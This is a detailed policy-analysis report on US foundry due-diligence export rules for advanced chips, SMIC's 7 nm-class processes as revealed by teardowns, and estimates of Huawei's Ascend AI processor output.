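Before 2025, a foundry largely depended on its customers to tell it whether a chip was controlled. US regulations define the main class of restricted AI chip, 3A090.a, by performance, but a foundry sees a pattern of shapes to print and may not know how fast the finished processor will run. In explaining the new rule, BIS (2025) noted that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file.

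In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then have another company package it into a larger processor, where the foundry would not see the final product.

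The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 required chip manufacturers to rely on what they can measure rather than on what customers tell them. The Biden administration issued it days before leaving office, along with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing.

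### The presumption and the 30-billion-transistor test

The rule begins with a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer, or with transistors that aren't flat, officials treat the chip as a restricted AI chip for data centres. The exporter then needs whatever licence such a chip would need, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

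- The designer is "approved" or "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and confirms the same.

If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The increases allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors with each generation.

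Nobody has to count the transistors. BIS defines the approximate number for each die as

transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the designer used all the space. The manufacturer then adds up the transistor counts for all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. The 910B's die, at 665 square millimetres, would count as having roughly 61 billion. Under this rule, TSMC would have had to seek a licence for Sophgo's order, whatever Sophgo had told it about the chip's purpose.

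The rule counts transistors across the whole package, so splitting a processor into smaller dies does not get around it. Two dies of 300 square millimetres would each pass the test alone, but together they have about 55 billion transistors and fail. The second and third routes therefore depend on who does the packaging, because a foundry that sends bare dies to an unknown packaging company can't confirm what the final product will contain.

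### Approved and authorised designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. A separate list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. Companies apply to join, and a committee of several US agencies examines their ownership, customers and record on export controls. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot be approved. BIS reasoned that such a company might be pressured to give foundries false information.

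"Authorised" is a temporary status for designers that BIS has not vetted. It covers companies headquartered in Taiwan or in countries that cooperate closely with US export controls, as long as they are not located in China and have no Chinese parent. They must agree to give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry reports this information to BIS, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025.

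The foundry must also fill in a vetting form for each authorised designer. Some questions concern signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If a "yes" answer remains unexplained, the foundry must investigate before it ships.

BIS first planned to end automatic authorisation on 13 April 2026, but later moved the date to 31 December (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After that, a designer in an allied country will have to apply for approval, and will keep its authorised status for only 180 days while it waits.

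### Industry's objections

One complaint was that the rule came too quickly. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) says the rule took effect on 16 January and companies had to comply with its main duties by 31 January. The comment period closed on 14 March, six weeks after that compliance date. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had already protested that the administration was rushing out the AI Diffusion Rule just before a change of president, without meaningful advice from industry. In March, SIA (2025) filed comments on the foundry rule too. Its members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, though the largest American designers were already on the rule's approved list and did not have to rely on a transistor count.

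A transistor count is also a crude measure of what a chip is for. The Chinese carmaker Nio has designed a 5 nm driver-assistance processor with more than 50 billion transistors, which counts as a data-centre chip under the test. BIS accepted this kind of error because a foundry can verify a transistor count. It also expected the burden to be small, because most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in countries that qualify for authorisation. It predicted only 375 additional licence applications a year.

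Small designers bear more of the burden than large ones such as Nvidia, which never needed the packaging-based routes. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (이, 2026), reports that these routes mainly served small and medium-sized companies without approved status.

### Doubts about whether the checks still applied

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not withdraw the foundry rule, which determines whether officials treat a chip as a restricted AI chip. Other provisions determine where such a chip needs a licence, and the AI Diffusion Rule had extended that requirement worldwide. Morrison Foerster writes that companies were left unsure which parts of the older framework remained valid.

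The uncertainty led the chairman of the House committee on China to ask the Commerce Department in 2026 to confirm that foundries still had to carry out the checks. The bureau's decision in April 2026 to extend the deadline for authorised designers suggests that they did, since an extension would have been pointless if the rule had lapsed.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published at the end of May, concerns Chinese companies' branches abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send restricted AI chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the recipient is in another country. A Chinese designer therefore could not avoid the requirement by having TSMC deliver to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

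But Chinese designers could still get some AI chips from TSMC without a licence, by keeping each processor below 30 billion transistors and having TSMC package it. Some still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Those chips were legal if they passed the transistor test, but Reuters could not verify the terms on which TSMC made them.

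### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced its next rule on 15 November as a measure against remote access to American AI chips, and did not mention foundries. But the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), also reduces "the number of pathways" by which manufacturers can overcome the presumption. BIS wanted the government to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries.

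According to 이, the two packaging routes are now closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country on the American lists of concern. They are also closed to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. BIS closed the routes to prevent Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia, dividing an AI processor into chips below the limit and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

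| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designer before 19 November 2026 | Chinese designer since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Not available | Not available |
| Foundry packages the chip and confirms its size | Available | Not available |
| Approved packaging company confirms its size | Available | Not available |

A Singaporean designer without a Chinese parent company can still apply for approval, but a Chinese designer can't, so the presumption is now in effect a fixed rule for its chips. The test also no longer singles out AI chips. A 3 nm phone processor with 19 billion transistors, such as the one Xiaomi introduced in 2025, was well below the old limit, but a Chinese company can no longer overcome the presumption for its phone chips.

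Front companies in allied countries remain a risk. A designer in Taiwan or Europe that hides its Chinese owner can still present itself as authorised, at least until the end of December 2026. The foundry can then rely only on its vetting form and its own inquiries, much as TSMC did with Sophgo.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

TSMC acted within a day or so. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and finer unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. In public, TSMC said only that it knew of the new rules and would comply with them as applicable.

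TSMC's reported guidance is in some respects stricter than the presumption, which does not cover flat-transistor chips at 28 nm. It requires staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies and main shareholders, where they operate, and who packages and ships their chips. These checks also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. TSMC faces a possible billion-dollar penalty, so it has good reason to refuse doubtful orders, even legal ones.

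The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Like Samsung, six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and there are reports of concern that they will lose business from designers in the newly restricted countries.

### A 7 nm chip with 25 billion transistors

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a 7 nm processor that has no HBM and, by the BIS formula, 25 billion transistors. The die would measure about 275 square millimetres. The company wants TSMC to make the processor and deliver it to China.

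Before 19 November 2026, TSMC would have had to presume that this was a restricted AI chip, because 7 nm is finer than 16 nm. The designer could not have avoided this by becoming approved or authorised, because Chinese companies were eligible for neither status. But if TSMC packaged the chip in Taiwan and confirmed that the total transistor count was below 30 billion, the presumption would no longer apply. An approved packaging company, such as Taiwan's ASE, could also confirm the count. TSMC could then ship without a licence, as long as it had no other reason to think that the chip was controlled or that the buyer was a front for Huawei. If the designer had insisted on a packaging company in China, the presumption would have remained.

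Since 19 November, TSMC has needed a licence regardless of where the chip is packaged or how large it is, because the designer is Chinese and the presumption still applies. A shipment already on its way that day might still have arrived under a 30-day transition clause, but the clause would not have covered wafers still in the factory.

Moving the design to 28 nm would be legal but hardly practical. That process fits around 15 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the design's 25 billion would need nearly 1,700 square millimetres, about twice the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The designer would have to split the processor across several dies, and TSMC's guidance rules out the advanced packaging that would join them closely. The designer could instead cut the design to a fraction of its size, or take the 7 nm version to SMIC and redo it for SMIC's design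 kit. If SMIC had capacity to spare from Huawei's orders, it would then get some of the practice on 7 nm wafers that TSMC had been getting.

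## What teardowns of SMIC-made chips show

SMIC publishes very little about the processes it has developed since 14 nm, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3. Most of what is publicly known comes from laboratories that buy a product containing a SMIC chip, take the chip out and cut it open. TechInsights has done most of these teardowns. SemiAnalysis now has its own laboratory in Oregon, and the study by Ahmad and Wagner was its first public report.

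### How a teardown works

Analysts start by X-raying the package and reading its markings, which can show the maker and the week of packaging. They then expose and photograph the die to find the processor cores and memory blocks and measure their area. They can also compare small features on the die, such as alignment marks, with those on chips of known origin to identify the foundry.

To identify the process generation, teardown analysts cut slices thin enough for electrons to pass through and examine them under an electron microscope. One cut runs across the fins that form the transistors' channels, and another at right angles runs across the gates. Wires in neighbouring layers also run at right angles to each other, so each cut shows only every other wiring layer.

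Two of the measurements largely determine how many transistors fit into a given area. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up a processor. A common measure of density combines two of these cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors per unit of area in a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors per unit of area in a flip-flop)

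A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, typically three gate pitches wide. SMIC's N+3 process has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, so a NAND gate covers 3 × 57 × 228, or about 39,000 square nanometres. Four transistors in that area is equivalent to 103 million per square millimetre. Flip-flops, which store one bit each, are somewhat denser, which brings the combined density to 113 million.

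The images can be misread. Ahmad and Wagner at first mistook one cross-section of Huawei's Kirin 9030 for an unusual type of logic, with rows of three and five fins. An X-ray analysis of the materials showed that it passed through a memory block beside the graphics processor. The two also warn that their smallest measurements come from a few cross-sections and are approximate.

### The mining chip of 2022

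In July 2022 TechInsights reported finding a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine sold by MinerVa. The chip was made with SMIC's N+1 process. According to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, the die covers only 19.3 square millimetres, and MinerVa said it had been in production since July 2021.

Observers disagreed about whether SMIC's process deserved the name "7 nm". Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, wrote that the industry had long expected the chip and had generally considered the process closer to 10 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found evidence for both views. The gates and the main wiring layer had the same spacing as on TSMC's 10 nm process, and the fins were further apart. But SMIC had fitted its cells into rows only six wires high, compared with 8.25 on TSMC's 10 nm process, and saved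 more area by separating neighbouring cells with a single narrow break. This gave the process a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to that of TSMC's first 7 nm process, and Jones concluded that it belonged in the 7 nm class.

A mining chip is an easy product for a new process because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. TechInsights described the SMIC-made chip as a possible stepping stone to a "true 7nm process" that would also have compact memory cells, which a phone processor needs in large numbers.

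### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei put the Kirin 9000S processor into its Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. TechInsights (2023) concluded from features on the die that SMIC had made it. The first measurements showed that the process was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm process but had larger dimensions than a 5 nm one. TechInsights then classified it as 7 nm from the spacing of gates, fins and wires. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes this process, N+2, as the most advanced TechInsights had seen from a Chinese foundry among those that supported a complete processor with built-in memory.

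The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei on its 5 nm process in 2020. Huawei had to fit its new processor into almost the same area on a less dense process. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei's N+2 phone chips had two AI cores instead of the Kirin 9000's three, probably to save space.

SMIC then kept the same process for about two years. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9020 of late 2024 had the same critical dimensions as the 9000S, according to Wccftech. Huawei made the 9020 more capable mainly by improving the design and using a larger die.

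### The Kirin 9030 and N+3

The next change came with the Kirin 9030, in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process that was denser than N+2 but still significantly less so than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured it and compared it with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process:

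| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Spacing of the main wiring between cells | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | about 93 | 113 | 108 |

Most of the N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report, and the N+2 density figure assumes that its cells have the same layout as those on N+3. The figures fit other evidence. Dividing N+2's cell height by its main wire spacing gives a row height of six wires, which TechInsights had found independently. One type of processor core, with almost the same design as in the Kirin 9020, shrank by about 22% on N+3, slightly more than the 18% that the cell dimensions imply.

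Later measurements show that gate pitch and cell height both fell by 9.5% from N+2. They contradict Tom's Hardware, which had inferred from TechInsights' wording that the basic transistor dimensions had hardly changed.

N+3's small lead over N6 comes entirely from its shorter cells. SMIC saved height partly by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6. N+3's fins are also taller and narrower than N6's. This shape is good for the transistor but harder to manufacture.

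The Kirin 9030 is much further behind as a finished processor than its density suggests. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple has better core designs as well as a newer TSMC process, so SMIC's process explains only part of the difference.

### Stacked dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026, gains density by stacking dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports two dies of about 121 square millimetres each. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which found most of the computing circuits on the upper die and memory directly beneath them. The short vertical connections reduce delay and power use. Both accounts attribute the upper die to the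 N+3 process and the lower one to N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

Huawei claims that the Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 55% more than the 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers but only the area of the package. Spread over two dies, 238 million is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, which is less than in the Kirin 9030 Pro. By Huawei's method, a stacked AMD processor made by TSMC would reach 460 million. The Kirin 9050 Pro is therefore evidence of progress in packaging, not of a new SMIC process.

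These measurements all come from cryptocurrency-mining and phone chips. TechInsights found TSMC dies inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor, as it had in the 910B.

### Patterning without EUV

Ahmad and Wagner found wires 38 and 40 nm apart in two layers of N+3, which is about as close as double patterning with DUV can place them. The finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. To make these with double patterning, SMIC would have had to print lines 65 nm apart, but a DUV machine can't print lines less than 72 nm apart, even in theory. SMIC must therefore have used self-aligned quadruple patterning, starting from lines 130 nm apart.

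The slices contain traces of the patterning method. Quadruple patterning produces several groups of lines with slightly different widths, and the finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. The fins were harder to explain. In the processor cores, their spacing could have come from an unusual form of double patterning with starting distances of 110 and 120 nm. But the analysts had also cut through a memory block by accident, and its fins were arranged differently. The only simple scheme that fitted both started with lines 128 nm apart and divided that spacing by four to make a 32 nm grid.

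Such close spacing leaves little room for alignment errors. The wires are about 23 nm wide and 32.5 nm apart from centre to centre, so the gap between neighbours is only about 10 nm. If the mask for a connection is misaligned by 5 nm, the connection shifts half the gap's width towards the next wire. N6 needs only double patterning for its finest wires, so TSMC avoids some of these patterning steps and their cost.

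A cross-section can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but Ahmad and Wagner don't claim to identify the light used to print a layer. The conclusion that SMIC has no EUV machine is based mainly on export records and the absence of any known delivery. The teardown shows that N+3 is possible without an EUV machine.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further process, which they call N+4, could match TSMC's 5 nm density of about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. To reach that density, SMIC would have to shrink its main wiring layer to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning there too. They think each change is feasible on its own, but that N+4 would take longer than N+3 and cost more. Jones put the limit of quadruple patterning at lines 20 nm apart, and reaching that limit would take many additional cutting masks.

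### The gap in years

Matching each SMIC process with the nearest TSMC process of similar density gives these gaps:

| SMIC process | First known product | Nearest TSMC process | TSMC's volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Mining chip, 2021 | First 7 nm process | 2018 | About 3 years |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | First 7 nm process | 2018 | About 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | N6 | 2020 | About 5 years |

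The three-year gap for N+1 understates SMIC's lag, because TSMC's process could already make complete phone processors in 2018. The other two comparisons suggest that SMIC has kept pace since 2023 without catching up. Bùi rates N+2 higher, equating it with N6, but its measured cell dimensions are closer to those of TSMC's first 7 nm process.

Density alone also understates how far SMIC is behind TSMC's best process. TSMC has made 5 nm chips since 2020, and six years later no published teardown has found a SMIC process as dense. TSMC has since introduced 3 nm and 2 nm processes. According to IT之家, the investment research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's new phone processor is only about three years behind Apple's, and that its predecessor was about four years behind. That estimate compares whole products, so it reflects Huawei's design and stacking as well as SMIC's manufacturing.

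### Yield, volume and cost

Any chip that a laboratory buys in a working phone has already passed the factory's tests, so the laboratory cannot tell how many others failed. The mining chip is so small that, under the simple yield formula, 82% of dies its size would work even at one defect per square centimetre, while almost no large AI processors would. The mining chip's existence therefore did not show that SMIC could make AI processors in useful numbers.

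Analysts guess at yield from a chip's structure. Tom's Hardware reported that TechInsights expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly spaced wires. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights also judged the process unsuitable for large data-centre chips. These are informed predictions that only production data could confirm.

Volume and cost are equally hard to infer from a die. Finding the Kirin 9030 in shops shows that SMIC makes it in quantity, but not whether it makes one million or twenty million. A reconstructed list of process steps helps in estimating cost, since more steps take more machine time, but it doesn't include what SMIC pays for its machines, how long they stand idle or how much the state contributes.

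### From resemblance to copying

TechInsights' first brief on the mining chip said that initial images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". Its fuller analysis the next month, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, instead described "many similarities". According to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, that analysis also found that the gates, fins and wires were spaced more widely than in other companies' processes.

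The first phrase, "close copy", lasted longer in press coverage. Wccftech's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC’s Chip Designs Say Reports* turned a remark about a manufacturing process into a claim about chip designs. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* later applied "close copy" to N+2, although TechInsights had used it to describe N+1.

Some resemblance was likely even if SMIC took nothing from TSMC. Both companies developed their first 7 nm processes for DUV machines from ASML and bought many of their other tools from the same suppliers. Any foundry that wants the densest wiring possible without quadruple patterning will put its wires about 40 nm apart.

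SMIC could also study TSMC's work legally. TSMC presented its 7 nm process at a conference in 2016, and from 2018 anyone could buy a phone with a chip made with it and cut the chip open. Learning from a purchased product is generally lawful, even if the result is a deliberate imitation. Similarities may also come from customers' requests. Huawei had designed chips for several TSMC processes, so it had good reason to ask SMIC for cells that suited its existing designs. Former TSMC engineers at SMIC, such as Liang Mong-song, could also have favoured solutions they already knew, even if they brought no documents with them.

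Jones argued that SMIC's process was not a simple copy of TSMC's, because its spacing was looser and it used a single break between cells, which TSMC introduced only with its second 7 nm process. In N+2 and N+3, one wiring layer has three wires for every two gates, whereas N6 has one wire per gate. Ahmad and Wagner list only a few other processes with the three-to-two ratio, including Intel's 10 nm process and TSMC's N7+, which Huawei had used. The finished wires would look the same whether SMIC took the idea from Intel's publications, Huawei, a TSMC document or its own experiments.

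But these differences don't prove that SMIC developed its process independently. A foundry with a stolen process flow might still have to widen the spacing because its engineers couldn't make the original dimensions work. Jones thought the wide gate pitch was a sign that SMIC was struggling with parts of the transistor. SMIC's speed is also ambiguous evidence. TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to go from 14 nm to 7 nm, compared with three for TSMC from 16 nm. Stolen documents could explain the faster pace, but so could following a company that had already shown what worked.

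TSMC had a better comparison in its first lawsuit against SMIC, because it could check the suspect chip against one from Chartered, SMIC's known licensor. A similar test today would look for features that SMIC shares with TSMC but not with Intel's 10 nm process, which was also developed without EUV. The strongest evidence of copying would be shared features with no technical purpose, such as an odd arrangement of test structures or a leftover process step. Even these would show only that SMIC had imitated TSMC, because it could have seen many of them in a purchased chip.

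Documents could settle how SMIC obtained the knowledge. If SMIC's process files contained TSMC's typing errors or its exact machine settings, theft would be hard to deny. Dated records of failed experiments that gradually led to the final settings would support independent development. Testimony from engineers and TSMC's logs of copied files could help connect a particular document to a step in SMIC's process.

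Resemblance will become an even weaker clue as SMIC's technology spreads. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Shanghai Huali at the government's direction, not by choice. A future teardown may find nearly identical structures in SMIC and Huali chips because of that license.

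## What production and equipment data show about China's progress

A teardown can't show how many chips SMIC makes or how many it discards. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its accounts don't report its most advanced processes separately. Analysts estimating China's AI chip output therefore have to start from factory capacity, memory supplies and what people in the industry tell them.

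### SMIC's accounts

The table draws on 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026) and Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). SMIC states its capacity as the equivalent number of older eight-inch (200-millimetre) wafers.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.19 billion |
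| Gross margin | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| Profit for SMIC's shareholders | about $190 million | $428 million |
| Monthly capacity, in eight-inch wafers | 1.02 million | 1.12 million |
| Share of capacity in use | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Revenue from Chinese customers | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| Wafer revenue from phone chips | 21.5% | 14.3% |

Little of this growth can be traced to AI processors. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited faster-growing demand for AI-related chips, but the ones he listed were power chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). AI servers need many of these chips, and older processes can make them.

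SMIC's prices also point to older processes. 凤凰网 calculates that the company earned about $1,008 per eight-inch wafer. That is equivalent to an average of about $2,270 for a 300-millimetre wafer, which has 2.25 times the area. TSMC typically charges around $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, so most of SMIC's output must sell for much less than that.

SMIC's profit also does not show that its 7 nm lines cover their costs. About a third of the quarter's total profit belonged to outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries. State funds, including the Big Fund, have invested in several of its factories and can accept lower returns than a private investor would. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that SMIC has faced pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its foreign equipment to the limit. A company that answered only to private shareholders might use the same machines for chips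 with better yields.

SMIC spent $1.84 billion on buildings and equipment in the second quarter and $1.09 billion in the third. It also put almost $2.3 billion into associated companies over the two quarters without naming them. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the money may not be for new factories. But if an associate built a factory, SMIC's published capacity would not include it.

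### Advanced capacity at SMIC and elsewhere

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity: 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Patel and colleagues call these figures conservative. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

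SMIC's revenue suggests that it either runs fewer than 60,000 advanced wafers a month or charges less for them than TSMC does. At $10,000 each, that many wafers would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, nearly 60% of SMIC's wafer revenue. Phone chips brought in only about $440 million, enough for at most 15,000 such wafers a month. AI and other processors would have to account for the remaining 45,000, far more than any estimate of AI chip output requires.

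China's advanced capacity may also extend beyond SMIC. CSIS's sources said that a Huawei factory in Dongguan and two companies, Pensun and Richard Chang's Qingdao company SiEn, had legally bought etching, deposition and inspection machines that SMIC needed. SiEn and Pensun reportedly assured American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, but the sources linked these machines to SMIC's target for 7 nm. The sources are unnamed, and no court has tested their account. If it is right, official figures for China's older capacity include machines meant for advanced chips.

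Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs several new factories itself, and cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But some of those machines went to Huawei's toolmaking affiliate, SiCarrier, to be taken apart and copied, so not all of the spending went toward producing wafers.

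### Estimates of Ascend output

Published estimates of how many Ascend processors Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Most of the low figures in the table come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The 600,000 figure comes from Bloomberg's sources, as cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

| Source | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 |
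|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | AI chips made in China | 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | Huawei's AI chips | 300,000 to 400,000 | none given |
| Bloomberg's sources | Ascend 910C only | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei's AI chips | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei's AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | All Ascends | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
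| Epoch AI | All Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates for 2025 differ partly because Huawei was using TSMC dies from the Sophgo orders. An Ascend with a TSMC die belongs in a count of Huawei's sales but arguably not in a count of chips made in China. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made all or nearly all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, most of which would have to wait for memory. Teardowns have found TSMC dies in both products, which is consistent with McGuire's suspicion, but laboratories have opened too few processors to determine what share TSMC made.

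The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in their assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around the end of 2025 and to depend on Chinese supplies after that. Epoch AI, writing in 2026, knew that Huawei had brought out a processor, the Ascend 950PR, that probably does without HBM. It built up its estimate from the memory available for each product:

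| Product | Source of memory | Processors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a type that China makes in quantity | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates how many more processors Huawei could make from its stockpile of HBM. Chinese companies had built up about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Huawei had already made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which would have used about 7.6 million stacks if, as Epoch AI assumes, one in five processors failed in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.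 Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of its stockpile in 2025.

The result is sensitive to the guess that Huawei's share of the stacks was 80%. If it had been 70%, only about 150,000 more 910Cs would have been possible. For processors with Chinese HBM, the two forecasts nearly agree, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000. But Epoch AI took its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement adds little independent support.

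Many of the people giving these figures also want to influence policy. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 supported its case that export controls were working, and McGuire, a former White House official, argues for keeping them. Nvidia benefits if Washington sees Huawei as a serious competitor, because that would strengthen the case for letting Nvidia sell in China. Huawei needs customers to believe it can deliver. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and campaigns for tighter controls on memory, yet its estimate for 2025 is among the highest.

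Other Chinese designers add less. Cambricon expected to make 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and wants to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Bloomberg sources cited by Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts cumulative sales of 470,000 chips by Alibaba's T-Head, 200,000 by Baidu's Kunlunxin, 170,000 by Cambricon and 160,000 by Hygon. Most of these chips are weak, and Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers.

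### From wafers to finished processors

Yield estimates for SMIC's large dies are around 20%. CSIS's sources gave this figure for 7 nm, and Tom's Hardware reports that about one in five of Cambricon's chips meets its specification. Neither SMIC nor Cambricon has confirmed these numbers, and they may be out of date.

A yield of 20% on the 910C's die, which measures 665 square millimetres, implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre in the simple yield formula. The dies of the Ascend 950 are smaller, at about 400 square millimetres. With the same defect density, 38% of them would work. Both processors use two dies, and about three quarters of 910Cs reportedly survive packaging. If the 950 does as well, one wafer gives the following:

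| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | about 140 |
| Working dies | 16 | 53 |
| Pairs of working dies | 8 | 26 |
| Finished processors | 6 | about 20 |

The smaller die more than triples the number of processors per wafer, though each processor contains less silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to get more processors from each wafer.

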